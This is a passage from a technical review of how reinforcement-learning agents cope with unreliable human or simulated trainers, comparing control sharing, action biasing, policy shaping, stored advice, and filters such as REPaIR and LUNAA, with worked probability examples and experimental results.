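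The results fit a risk of following wrong advice that compounds with each step. At an accuracy of 0.75, with advice on a quarter of the steps, lowering obedience from 1 to 0.25 raises the chance of getting through the 23 states of the shorter route without following a wrong suggestion from about 23% to 70%. Obedience stayed constant during each run, so the wrong advice never wore off. Cruz and colleagues suggest starting with high obedience, lowering it as the learner gains experience, and raising it again if the learner enters unfamiliar territory and its reward drops.

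The corridor may also explain why Mesto and Cruz found that advice helped at an accuracy of 0.6 but did little or nothing at 0.4. Wrong advice in their experiments was always the worst move, which on an open grid usually leads directly away from the goal. An agent that follows the advice therefore gets closer to the goal on average only if the trainer is right more than half the time. Mesto and Cruz tested no accuracy between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true threshold could well be 0.5.

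Their own explanation is that frequent wrong advice misdirects the Q-value updates. This is less convincing, because a Q-learning update is correct for whatever action the agent took. In this task, wrong advice mainly wastes time, and the learner has only ten episodes before the goal moves again.

### Why control sharing succeeded in 2012 and failed in 2013

Control sharing was one of the two best methods in Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments and the worst in Griffith and colleagues' comparison a year later. Most of the difference comes from how long the trainer kept control and how good the advice was.

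In Knox and Stone's first task, mountain car, the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill, so the car has to roll back and forth to gain speed. It loses one point per step until it reaches the top. For this task, Knox and Stone fitted two models, each to the recorded feedback of a different trainer. For the second task, cart pole, they fitted one model to a researcher's feedback. They kept the models fixed while the reinforcement learner ran.

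The learner played 500 episodes of mountain car, in at least 40 runs, or 150 episodes of cart pole. Knox and Stone tried a range of starting weights for each method and, except with Q augmentation, reduced the weight after every episode.

Unlike action biasing and control sharing, Q augmentation beat both SARSA alone and the trainer's model only in cart pole, and it earned significantly less there than those two methods. Reward shaping made no significant difference in cart pole but improved on SARSA alone in mountain car. Knox and Stone also ranked the methods on how each did at its worst weight and how wide its range of useful weights was, so action biasing and control sharing did not succeed only because of careful tuning.

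The weight in these experiments fell on a schedule, regardless of how much feedback the trainer had given. If control sharing starts at a weight of 1 and loses 2% per episode, as in the earlier TAMER+RL experiments, the trainer chooses about 50 episodes' worth of actions out of 500. The learner has the rest of the run to recover. In Griffith and colleagues' version, the trainer kept commenting throughout, and every comment raised the weight again.

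The trainer models also reduced the effect of some mistakes. The cart-pole model used k-nearest neighbours, which predicts feedback for a situation from the most similar recorded situations, so a single mistaken button press has limited influence. In a table that stores feedback for each state separately, the same mistake can determine what the agent does in that state.

The 2012 experiments did not control the trainers' error rate. The trainers may have been right 95% of the time or 70%, so the experiments cannot show at what accuracy control sharing starts to do harm. Griffith and colleagues' results show this for one version of the method, in which the trainer's influence hardly fades. Together, the two studies support only the conclusion that control sharing works well with a reasonably good trainer whose influence ends early, and badly with a poor trainer whose influence persists.

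Knox and Stone's second set of experiments supports the same conclusion. A researcher trained the agent live for the first 16 of 500 episodes in mountain car or the first 12 of 150 in cart pole. In other runs, the researcher waited for 20 or 25 episodes and then trained for a slightly shorter period. Both methods beat SARSA alone in every condition. Even the weakest result, for control sharing with late training in cart pole, was almost twice SARSA's reward. However, with three runs per condition, the differences were not statistically significant. The trainer was also an expert, who stopped giving feedback after at most 12 episodes of cart pole.

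Control sharing has another weakness in live training. The agent switches abruptly between the trainer's preferred policy and its own, so it may make good and bad moves in rapid succession. Knox and Stone warn that this makes it hard to give clear feedback. The method could therefore make the advice it depends on less accurate. Experiments that simulate trainers with a fixed error rate cannot show this effect.

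### Stored suggestions

Some programs store advice so that the trainer does not have to repeat it. This makes good advice more useful, but it can also make a program repeat a trainer's one-time mistake indefinitely.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) tested this on mountain car, dividing the car's position and speed into 400 states with three actions in each. The learner always carries out a new suggestion and stores it for later visits to that state. The probability that it follows a stored suggestion starts at 80% and falls by 5% per episode. If that means 5 percentage points, the learner no longer follows stored advice after 16 episodes. If it means 5% of the current probability, the learner still follows stored advice about 10% of the time after 41 episodes.

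This procedure comes from Fernández and Veloso's *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, in which an agent divides its choices between an old policy, the policy it is learning and random exploration. Knox and Stone regard this method as equivalent to control sharing.

A first experiment compared a learner using this fading reuse with one that always obeyed its stored advice, both taught by a simulated trainer that was right 95% of the time. At first, both learners did much better than Q-learning alone. As the always-obedient learner stored more advice, it began to fail, until the car could no longer build up enough speed to climb the hill. The learner with fading reuse stayed ahead of Q-learning.

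A trainer with 95% accuracy could cause complete failure because the learner stores its wrong advice. In later tests with the same trainer, the learner stored an average of 255 suggestions per run, of which about 13 would be wrong. The learner repeats a stored wrong move every time it returns to that state, and the simulated trainer never advises on that state again. If advice weren't stored, the trainer would probably give a good suggestion on the next visit. A few states with wrong stored advice near the bottom of the valley are enough to trap the car.

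Bignold and colleagues then compared learners that store advice with learners that discard it after one use. Each learner ran a hundred times with each of three simulated trainers, which differed in accuracy and availability. The middle trainer's levels came from an earlier trial with people, and the lowest trainer's levels were half of those.

| Form of advice | Accuracy | Availability | Discarded after one use | Stored, with fading reuse |
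|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong labels | 100% | 100% | Fast learning | Slightly slower than discarded advice |
| Right/wrong labels | 48% | 27% | Solved the task, but not in the best way | Faster than Q-learning alone |
| Right/wrong labels | 24% | 13% | Did not solve the task | Did not solve the task |
| Suggested actions | 100% | 100% | Fast learning | Equally fast |
| Suggested actions | 95% | 47% | Faster than Q-learning alone | Almost as fast as with perfect advice |
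| Suggested actions | 47% | 24% | Better than stored advice | Worse than discarded advice |

For suggested actions, storing advice helped when the trainer was usually right and hurt when it was usually wrong. With the trainer that was 47% accurate, a learner without storage follows a wrong suggestion on about 12% of its visits to a state, because the trainer gives advice only 24% of the time. In states with stored advice, that rate starts at about 42%. Storage makes the learner follow advice more often, so low accuracy does more harm.

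The labels worked differently. The program added them to the reward, so this half of the experiment tested reward shaping. With the 48% trainer, the learner that discarded its advice received an average of 486,503 labels per run, and they kept distorting the reward until the end. The learner with storage accepted only one label for each action in each state, received 117 in all, and replayed them less and less often. It probably did better because the wrong feedback ended.

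Labels that are wrong more than half the time still beat no advice, possibly because of how the program produces errors. Bignold and colleagues describe it as replacing the best action with one of the others. If the trainer then judges the agent's move against the replacement, it approves of the best action 48% of the time but of each of the two others only about 26% of the time, so the labels favour the best action. At the lowest accuracy, the corresponding figures are 24% and 38%, so the labels favour the wrong actions. On this reading, chance level is one third, which fits the success of one trainer and the failure of the other.

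Stored advice can do harm even when the trainer knows the right moves. In another test, the simulated trainer gave advice only at the bottom of the valley, and the learner ended with a worse policy than Q-learning alone. Bignold and colleagues think the advice faded too slowly. But they also describe the advice for this task as optimal before the program adds errors, so slow fading cannot be the whole explanation. The best move for an agent that handles the rest of the task well may be a poor choice for an agent that handles it badly.

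### Advice reused in the wrong place

Storing advice for exact states is of little use in tasks with continuous measurements, such as the angle of a pole, because the agent almost never meets the same state twice. Liang and Cruz found that a learner storing advice this way reused it 18 times in Cart-Pole, once in a version with continuous forces, and never on their four-legged robot. Their own method reuses advice in similar states and lets it fade more slowly than Bignold and colleagues' design does.

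Correct advice can become wrong when the program averages it across similar states, because those states may need different actions. In the version of Cart-Pole with continuous forces, the new method learned faster at first but earned less reward later. Liang and Cruz attribute the decline to inappropriate advice that had been averaged into the program's actions. If the pole leans slightly left in one stored state and slightly right in another, the correct forces might be −0.2 and +0.2. Their average is zero, which corrects neither lean. These two actions would still pass the program's check that stored actions lie close together.

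On the four-legged robot, letting the program reuse advice across less similar states led to more reuse and better early performance, but it eventually prevented the agent from converging. Roughly correct advice helps an untrained agent but holds it back once it has learned to do better. Liang and Cruz propose letting stored advice fade faster or combining fewer stored suggestions as training goes on.

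### General rules

A trainer can also state a rule that covers many states at once. In mountain car, two rules that amount to "push in the direction the car is already moving" replaced about 250 separate suggestions, and the learner did about equally well. However, a mistake in a rule affects every state the rule covers.

Imperfect rules can still help a learner. Bignold and colleagues also tested a simulated car that earned its current speed as reward at every step and lost 100 points for a collision. The trainer gave the car two rules for turning away from an obstacle, one for each side. This advice is sometimes wrong, since staying close to an obstacle can allow a higher speed. The car with the rules still drove for longer and earned more reward than one using Q-learning alone. The rules guided only its choice of action, and their influence faded over time.

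*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* describes a ladder rule that harmed learning in a simplified version of the video game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her young. The researchers applied the rule by raising the Q-value of going up on a ladder. The agent learned to climb down and up again repeatedly because the raised value made each return to the ladder look worthwhile.

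An update rule in that paper's full method shows how this can happen. When the agent takes an advised action, the program sets that action's Q-value at least a small margin above those of all other actions. Suppose the margin is one point, the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent is near the top of a ladder. Stepping down and climbing back takes two steps, so stepping down is worth 0.99² times the value of going up. Going up must be worth one point more than that, which raises its value to 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50 points, even if the game gives no reward. An agent that has already reached the platform above would turn back to the ladder unless it expected more than about 50 points from going on.

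In this case the advice had changed the Q-values, so following it less often would not directly remove the error. The agent would keep returning to the ladder until ordinary updates corrected those values. Under action biasing or control sharing, the same rule could make the agent waste time on a ladder that leads nowhere, but it could not teach the agent that repeated climbing is valuable in itself.

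The measured harm was smaller than the account of the loop suggests. The researchers had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, write rules for good play and checked how many the learned policy followed. In the version without enemies, the policy followed all three rules with no advice, with the ladder rule alone and with reward shaping alone. It followed two when the ladder rule and reward shaping were combined. When a monkey threatened the kangaroo, the policy followed only one rule in four under each of these conditions.

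Advice worked better when the learner could ask an expert up to three times, each time about the state in which its policy was least certain. With the monkey present, the learner obeyed three of the four rules if the expert named only the best action, and all four if the expert also said which facts made that action right. Those facts limit where the learner applies the advice, unlike a rule about every ladder.

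## What if the learner trusts the trainer too much?

Advise, a policy shaping method, avoids the loops that can spoil reward shaping, but it depends on an estimate of the trainer's accuracy. If the estimate is too high, the learner treats weak evidence as strong. The error can last, because Advise never discards its label counts and has no influence weight that fades. In the main 2013 comparison, Advise stayed close to the no-advice baseline even when the trainer was right only 55% of the time, but Griffith and colleagues had given it the trainer's true accuracy, which a designer usually has to guess.

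### How a high assumed accuracy magnifies mistakes

Suppose a trainer with a true accuracy of 0.55 labels the best action in some state nine times. Mistaken labels outnumber correct ones in about 38% of cases, and by at least three in about 17%.

When labels against the best action outnumber those for it by three, their effect depends on the accuracy Advise assumes. At 0.8, each label changes the odds by a factor of 4, so a lead of three puts the odds at 64 to 1 against the best action. At 0.55, the factor is only 1.22 and the odds are 1.8 to 1. If the state has two actions and the learner's own experience gives the best one a probability of 0.9, Advise lowers that to 0.12 with an assumed accuracy of 0.8 and to 0.83 with 0.55.

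A poor trainer often produces leads of this size. If the trainer keeps labeling the best action, wrong labels will at some point outnumber right ones by three in 55% of states when the accuracy is 0.55, but in only 1.6% when it is 0.8. At 0.55, the lead reaches ten in 13% of states. With a lead of ten, a learner that assumes an accuracy of 0.8 calculates odds of a million to one against the best action, although the correct odds are only about 7 to 1.

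If the trainer's mistakes are independent, correct labels eventually outnumber mistaken ones even when each label has only a 0.55 probability of being correct. After 1,000 labels, the correct ones should lead by about 100, and chance typically shifts that lead by only about 30.

In practice, recovery can be slow because the trainer evaluates only the actions the agent takes. Once Advise rates the best action as bad, the agent rarely takes it, so it gets few new labels for it. To recover, the agent has to learn that the alternatives are worse. The trainer disapproves of a bad action only 55% of the time, so if that action has three more approvals than disapprovals, it takes about 30 more labels to cancel the lead.

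### Does enough feedback reveal the best policy?

Griffith and colleagues claim that enough feedback reveals the optimal policy unless C is exactly 0.5. If errors are independent, the labels do contain enough information to identify that policy, but Advise can use it only if the assumed accuracy is on the same side of 0.5 as the true accuracy. If the learner assumes 0.8 and the true accuracy is 0.45, every hundred labels on an action move its count about ten further in the wrong direction. Assuming 0.8 when the true accuracy is 0.55 does less damage, because each action's count still ends up with the correct sign.

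The claim depends on Griffith and colleagues' assumption that errors are random noise, so it fails when a trainer always makes the same mistake in a state. Each repetition then strengthens the wrong conclusion. The odds against the best action reach a million to one after ten labels at an assumed accuracy of 0.8, and after 69 labels at 0.55. Assuming a lower accuracy therefore delays the error but does not prevent it. If the trainer makes such mistakes in only some states, more feedback makes the learner more confident in both its correct and incorrect conclusions.

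The learner's own experience may not be enough to correct this. In the earlier low-temperature Boltzmann example, the Q-values favoured the better action by about 600,000 to 1. Those odds stop growing once the Q-values settle, while the odds from repeated labels keep growing. Ten identical wrong labels are enough to outweigh the Q-values if the learner assumes the trainer's accuracy is 0.8, and 67 are enough if it assumes 0.55. Lowering the temperature during training would let the odds from the Q-values grow as well. A Bayesian Q-learner becomes more certain as it gains experience, so the outcome depends on whether its own evidence or the trainer's grows faster.

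The labels never enter the Q-values, so a designer can remove them after training and still recover a good policy if the agent tried the better actions often enough.

### The 2013 test of wrong assumptions

Griffith and colleagues tested learners that assumed the trainer was right 100%, 80% or 55% of the time. The trainer commented on half the actions and was actually right 80% of the time. They ran each learner 500 times for 300 episodes in the small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger.

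When the learner assumed a feedback accuracy of 0.55, it made almost no use of the labels, so its learning curves were similar to those of the no-advice baseline. Assuming 1.0 worked better than assuming the true value, which is surprising because a method that combines evidence by Bayes' rule should do best with correct numbers.

A likely explanation is that Advise explores by choosing each action with the probability it assigns to that action being optimal. Suppose a single "right" label makes one of two actions 80% likely to be optimal, and the learner has no other evidence. Advise takes that action 80% of the time, so its chance of picking the optimal one is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A learner that assumed perfect accuracy would always take the labelled action and be right 80% of the time. Overestimating the labels' accuracy reduces exploration, which helps when labels are frequent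 and mostly correct.

Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating the trainer's accuracy can also lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare. One mistaken label may then keep the agent away from the best action until the trainer has criticised the alternatives. That takes a few visits if the trainer comments on half of the agent's actions, and hundreds if the trainer comments on 1%. They still recommend using the closest overestimate of the true accuracy. That is hard to choose without knowing the true value, and they tested no trainer with a true accuracy below 0.8.

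Later experiments filled part of this gap. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* fixed the assumed accuracy at 0.8 in the small Pac-Man game and varied the true accuracy of a trainer who commented on 20% of actions. A wrong assumption severely affected performance. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) ran a similar test with true accuracies of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the learner did poorly whenever the true value differed from the assumed 0.8. An overestimate of 0.2 helped when the true accuracy was 0.8 but did harm when it was 0.6, although the two experiments used different base learners. At 0.4 and 0.2, where most labels were wrong, the learner also drew the opposite conclusion from the one the labels supported.

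### Ten trust settings and six kinds of trainer

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran the broadest test of mismatched trust, using errors tied to particular states. Their simulated agent had to put four of sixteen objects in one bin and two in another. It could add an object to either bin, remove one from either, or end the task. Ending correctly earned 100 points, ending too early or with the wrong numbers lost 10, and every other action lost one. If the agent had not finished within 100 actions, the episode ended and it lost 10 points.

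A perfect trainer approved of every addition or removal that brought a bin closer to the right number, approved of ending the task at the right moment, and disapproved of everything else. The researchers then varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0% to 100%.

They combined this feedback with Q-learning through control sharing with probability p (which they call TAMER-P), action biasing with weight w (TAMER-W) and policy shaping with an assumed accuracy C. Each method had ten trust settings, from 0.1 to 1.0 for p and w, and from 0.01 to 0.99 for C. They left out C = 0.5, which is the same as plain Q-learning. Each result averages 30 runs of 100 episodes.

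Performance was best when the trust setting matched the quality of the feedback. A high setting made full use of good feedback but did badly when the feedback was poor. Policy shaping could also learn from a trainer who was always wrong, because a value of C below 0.5 reverses the labels. The other two methods had no negative settings, so they could only give the feedback less weight.

The trainer's influence hardly faded in this experiment because the researchers reduced p and w by only 0.01% per episode, or about 1% over the whole run. At p = 0.8, control sharing therefore let the trainer choose roughly four out of five actions until the end. This makes the test harsh for control sharing, which depends on fading to recover from bad advice.

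Action biasing was better protected against wrong labels because each label was worth only plus or minus one point. At w = 1, approval and disapproval differ by two points. With the discount factor of 0.8, a good first move is worth about 22.5 points and a wasted one about 17. Once the Q-values were accurate, even labels that were always wrong could not have reversed the choice. They could still delay learning, since the Q-values start close together.

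Policy shaping had no such limit. At the temperature of 0.5, the same 5.5-point gap gives odds of about 60,000 to 1 for the good move, but about eight repeated wrong labels outweigh that at an assumed accuracy of 0.8. The agent starts all 100 episodes in this state, so it has many chances to receive them. The researchers kept the label count between −50 and 50, but only to prevent numerical errors, and a count of 50 still gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 at the same assumed accuracy.

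### Filtering feedback by the episode's reward

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues address this problem with a filter called REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources). Before the learning method uses a label, REPaIR checks it against the task's reward and keeps, drops or inverts it.

For every action in every state, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any episode that included it. It places this record on a scale from 0, for the lowest record in the table, to 1, for the highest:

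score = (record − lowest record) / (highest record − lowest record)

Trust in a "right" label equals the score, and trust in a "wrong" label is 1 minus the score. REPaIR keeps a label if trust reaches an upper threshold, inverts it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and otherwise drops it.

Suppose the highest record is 94 points, which is the best possible result, and the lowest is −106. An action whose best episode earned 90 points scores (90 + 106)/200 = 0.98. If the trainer approved of the action, the trust is 0.98 and REPaIR keeps the label. If the trainer disapproved, the trust is 0.02, so REPaIR inverts the label for control sharing and policy shaping, where the lower threshold was 0.05, and drops it for action biasing, where the lower threshold was 0.

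The researchers compared each filtered method, with its trust fixed at 0.8, to its unfiltered version at each of the ten trust settings. The table shows in how many of these ten comparisons the filtered version did significantly better, about the same or significantly worse.

| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 4 |
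| 20% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 6 / 4 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 / 3 |

The filter helped most when feedback was correct in 40% of states. At that accuracy, it beat all ten settings of action biasing and of policy shaping, and eight of the ten for control sharing. No single trust value suits such a trainer, because trusting the labels gives the agent wrong advice in 60% of states and reversing them gives it wrong advice in the other 40%. A filter can do better by evaluating each state separately.

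With perfect feedback, learners using the REPaIR filter did worse than half of the unfiltered control-sharing settings and six of the ten unfiltered action-biasing settings. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain that unfiltered methods with high trust can take full advantage of correct feedback. The filter also damages some correct labels. If the agent puts one object too many in a bin, takes it out again and then finishes perfectly, the episode earns 92 points. The extra placement therefore scores 0.99, and trust in the trainer's correct disapproval of it is only 0.01. As a result, REPaIR inverts the label for control sharing and policy shaping, and drops it for action biasing. The filter is much better at detecting actions that ruin an episode than actions that only waste time.

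Policy shaping may not escape this loss. With 100% accurate feedback, its filtered version beat six of the ten settings, matched one and lost to three. But five of the ten have a C below 0.5, which turns perfect feedback into perfectly wrong feedback, and the filtered version probably beat all of them. If so, it beat only one of the other five, matched one and lost to three. A designer who expected a good trainer would have chosen from those other five.

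The paper's own summary is more favourable. It reports that the filter matched or improved performance at five of the six levels of feedback quality for control sharing and action biasing, and at all six for policy shaping. It counts a level as a success if the filter matches or beats more than half of the settings. Control sharing at 60% therefore counts as a success, although the filtered version lost to four of the ten settings, matched six and beat none.

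To judge whether to take advice at all, it is more useful to compare the methods with plain Q-learning. With the filter, action biasing and policy shaping beat Q-learning when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, and control sharing beat it at 80% and 100%. The filter improved the methods most at 40%, but none of them significantly beat Q-learning there. At that level, REPaIR mostly undid harm that a designer could also have avoided by ignoring the trainer.

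REPaIR does not require the trainer's accuracy to be known, but it replaces that one setting with two thresholds that depend on the task and the learning method. The upper threshold was 0.85 for control sharing, 0.95 for action biasing and only 0.35 for policy shaping. These differences are too large for a designer to simply copy the values to a new problem.

The researchers also tried policy shaping on a real robot arm that had to move over a 4 by 4 grid and grasp a cup. Its feedback came from the camera system that lost sight of the cup when the gripper was in the way. Over five runs of 40 episodes per version, the area under the learning curve averaged 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 without it at C = 0.8, and 1,027 without it at C = 0.2. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The low result at C = 0.2 makes sense because that setting reverses the labels, and the camera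 was mostly right. REPaIR's gain of about 6% over C = 0.8 is too small to support a conclusion from five runs. The test did not include Q-learning without feedback.

### Unreliable action advice

A learner that receives action advice must decide whether to trust a suggestion before acting on it. It cannot correct bad advice by inverting it, because knowing that "up" is wrong still leaves three possible moves. Scherf and colleagues adapted REPaIR's idea to this problem in a method called LUNAA (learning from unreliable action advice). LUNAA calculates trust separately for each state, using up to three signals.

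The first signal is consistency. The program stores the last ten suggestions for a state and calculates

consistency = max(0, (share of suggestions naming this action − 0.5) / 0.5)

An action that the trainer named eight times out of ten gets 0.6, and one named five times or fewer gets zero. LUNAA also uses REPaIR's reward score, and it can use signs of hesitation, such as a slow response. The trust is the lowest of these values, so a single low value is enough to make it low. The learner rejects a suggestion with a probability of at least 1 minus the trust. That probability also rises over the episodes, as the learner gains confidence in its own policy.

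These rules explain why LUNAA coped with varying mistakes in the grid game but not with a constant one. Most of the varying mistakes fell short of a majority, so they got a consistency of zero, while the constant mistake had perfect consistency. The reward score probably did little to reveal the constant mistake either, since an agent that wastes a step can still reach the goal and earn almost full points. The learner therefore followed the constant mistake until its own confidence was high enough to override the advice.

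Adding simulated hesitation solved this problem. The program marked wrong advice as uncertain and correct advice as certain, with a 5% error rate in each direction. LUNAA then learned faster than the agent without advice, even when the mistake was constant. It stayed ahead when half of the correct advice looked uncertain, but fell behind when half of the wrong advice looked certain. Rejecting good advice does little harm because the learner can still find the answer itself, but wrong advice that looks certain passes all three checks.

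The experiments with 28 people suggest that confident mistakes are common. In one of the sorting tasks, the objects and boxes had matching colours that had nothing to do with weight. Nobody told the participants the rule, and many sorted by colour. Those who received no feedback on the results were slightly faster at choosing a box, which they often got wrong, than at making other decisions (medians of 1.60 and 1.81 seconds).

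Hesitation was a better signal when people could tell they did not know. In another task, participants knew that weight mattered but had to guess the weight of unfamiliar objects. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds for familiar ones. Facial movements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers excluded seven bearded participants because the software could not read their faces well.

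Even without signs of hesitation, LUNAA learned the colour task faster than an agent without advice. It also beat a learner whose self-confidence rose on a fixed schedule, regardless of the state. This seems to contradict the grid game, because the participants' mistake was systematic. LUNAA could detect the mistake because the robot's description of a state included an object's weight but not its colour. If heavy objects came in both colours, a person who sorted by colour would give inconsistent advice, recommending different boxes for the same described state. Sorting errors also scored −10 points instead of +10, which made them easier to recognise from the reward.

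### Learning each trainer's accuracy

Another approach is to keep Advise but estimate the trainer's accuracy during training rather than assume it. The 2021 and 2025 papers both base this estimate on the learner's current beliefs. If the learner gives an action a 90% chance of being optimal, a "right" label for it counts as 0.9 of a correct answer and 0.1 of a mistake. The trainer's estimated accuracy is the share of correct answers across all labels. That estimate changes the weight of the labels, which changes the learner's beliefs, so the program repeats the calculation until the values settle.

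The agent can estimate each trainer's accuracy without circular reasoning because it also learns from the task's reward. As it gains experience, its Q-values indicate which actions are good, and it gives a low accuracy estimate to a trainer who often contradicts them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, the estimates for eight simulated trainers with accuracies from 0.2 to 0.9 all converged to the true values. Learning from all eight this way worked better than plain Q-learning or assuming an accuracy of 0.8 for every trainer. As expected, trainers with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally useful on their own.

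Erskine and colleagues replaced the single estimate of the trainer's accuracy with a probability distribution, which also represents how uncertain the estimate is. In Pac-Man, this learner performed well at all four true accuracies, from 0.2 to 0.8. The best result, however, came from a learner that correctly assumed an accuracy of 0.8. Estimating the accuracy protects the learner against a bad guess, but it performs less well than it would if it knew the right value.

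That loss depends partly on the learner's starting assumption. Erskine and colleagues began with an accuracy of 0.9 for every trainer and gave this assumption the weight of 100 labels. Even if the learner already knew the best action in every state, a trainer with an accuracy of 0.3 would have to give 200 labels before the estimate fell to 0.5. Until then, the learner would assume that most of the trainer's advice was right.

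Their program also requests feedback on the actions it is most uncertain about. They tested it in a type 1 diabetes simulator, where it chooses insulin doses for virtual patients. Five simulated trainers with accuracies from 0.3 to 0.9 each commented about 10% of the time. For the virtual adult, blood glucose stayed in the healthy range 60.6% of the time without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and 88.6% with feedback on the uncertain ones. A group of trainers can therefore still be very helpful even if one of them is mostly wrong.

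Both papers estimate one accuracy for each trainer across all states, which does not solve the problem of repeated mistakes. A trainer who is right in 80% of states gets an estimate of about 0.8, but repeating the same wrong label in the other 20% can still produce overwhelming odds in its favor. Adding trainers helps only if they make different mistakes. The program multiplies their evidence as though their errors were independent, so each trainer who shares a misunderstanding increases the odds in its favor. The 2021 paper suggests estimating accuracy separately for groups of states, but does not test this.

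A learner also needs the task's reward to recognise that a single trainer is usually wrong. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) studied learners that lack this reward and have to infer one from experts' comparisons of pairs of behaviours. Their method gives each expert a trust value that can be positive, zero or negative, and a negative value reverses the expert's judgements. But reversing both the inferred reward and every trust value explains the comparisons equally well. The method therefore starts from a neutral reward and equal trust in every expert, so that the majority determines which version it learns.

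Hosseini and colleagues found that the method identified the correct direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one who always preferred the worse option. It never did so with one reliable expert and three who always preferred the worse option. When an expert reversed only some judgements, the method gave that expert's judgements little weight instead of inverting them. Like the two Advise-based methods, it uses one trust value per expert for all situations, and they leave trust that varies with the state to future work.

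## How accurate are real human trainers, and do the methods survive their errors?

People's accuracy seems to depend heavily on the kind of advice they give. In one trial, people who suggested actions were right about 95% of the time, while those who judged actions were right only about 48% of the time. But when 26 people judged recorded games of Pac-Man, a policy-shaping learner did better with their labels than with no labels or with a simulated trainer. That experiment did not measure the people's accuracy, and no experiment appears to have compared all four methods with human trainers at different levels of accuracy.

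### People and a simulated trainer in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues recorded themselves playing Pac-Man, sometimes winning and sometimes dying. In the recordings, Pac-Man paused after each move, and volunteers pressed one key if the move was correct, another if it was bad, or pressed neither. Each volunteer played the game for five minutes and judged a practice video, then judged a five-minute video on each of two boards. All the volunteers saw the same moves, so any difference in the results came from their judgements.

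A learner then received one volunteer's labels all at once and played 1,000 games, using policy shaping with an assumed accuracy of 0.7. For comparison, a program labeled the same videos using one policy that always won. It labeled moves good if they matched this policy and bad if they did not, and gave no feedback on moves that had not come up while it was learning the policy.

The scores below are the expected reward of the learner's current policy, averaged over the 1,000 games, so faster learning gives a higher score.

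| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People with open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

With open-ended instructions, people raised the score twice as much as the simulated trainer did on the first board and over three times as much on the second. The published confidence intervals are too narrow because they were calculated as if 30 learning runs for each of 26 volunteers were 780 independent samples. But even if all the variation came from differences between volunteers, the margin of error would be only about 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second, and people would still be clearly ahead.

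Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated trainer to do better, but it had marked some winning moves as bad because its own policy would have chosen different ones. It still helped the learner, since its labels were right when only one move would escape the ghost. Yu and colleagues' volunteers outdid their simulated trainer because it made the same kind of error.

The formula for combining labels probably made these mistakes more harmful. Cederborg and colleagues used the general version of Advise, in which approval can at most double an action's weight relative to an unlabelled one, while disapproval can shrink it without limit. At an assumed accuracy of 0.7, five "wrong" labels divide the weight by about 35, so wrongly condemning a good move does more harm than failing to praise it.

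This was a mild test of whether policy shaping survives human error. Q-learning always eventually found an optimal policy on these boards, so bad labels could only delay it. The low temperature also gave the labels little influence, since the difference between one approval and one disapproval counted as much as 1.3 points of Q-value, about an eighth of the reward for a food pellet. Because the volunteers judged recordings made before learning began, they could not respond to the learner's mistakes or grow tired of seeing them repeated.

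### Accuracy against a single policy

The simulated trainer was 100% accurate when judged by its own winning policy. The volunteers probably scored lower on that measure because they approved of other ways to win, yet they were better teachers. Agreement with one optimal policy can therefore understate how good a trainer is.

Suppose a quarter of the moves in a recording are winning moves that the reference policy would not make. A person who judges every move correctly then disagrees with the policy on that quarter and gets an accuracy of 75%. If a designer passes this figure to Advise, the learner gives each label much less weight than it should. A fairer measure would count every action that ties for the highest long-run value as correct, but calculating it requires solving the task completely.

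People also change their standards as the agent improves, like an animal trainer who first rewards a rat for approaching a chain and later only for pulling it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes trainers who praise an imperfect action because it improves on the agent's current behaviour, then criticise the same action once the agent has mastered it. The early praise is an error when measured against a fixed optimal policy, but it points the agent in a useful direction.

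In Advise, five early approvals and five later disapprovals of the same action cancel out, as though the trainer had never commented. A program that kept only the latest label would adapt at once when the trainer changed their mind, but a single mistaken label would mislead it more easily.

### What silence means

The volunteers in the Pac-Man experiment gave no label about 30% of the time. Advise ignores silence, which is correct only if the trainer is equally likely to stay silent after good and bad actions, and many people are not. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), some trainers mainly reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, some mainly punish, and some are largely inactive. A person's experience with training pets can affect which strategy they use.

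Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, modelled trainers' feedback strategies so that a learner could also use silence as evidence. If a trainer praises 90% of good actions and never comments on bad ones, silence is ten times as likely after a bad action as after a good one. If the trainer instead criticises 90% of bad actions and never comments on good ones, silence is ten times as likely after a good action as after a bad one.

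Cederborg and colleagues tried to change what their volunteers meant by silence. After the first round, they told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would treat silence as "good", and the other half that he would treat it as "bad". Both groups then rated the same moves again in mirror images of the earlier videos, so the repetition wasn't obvious.

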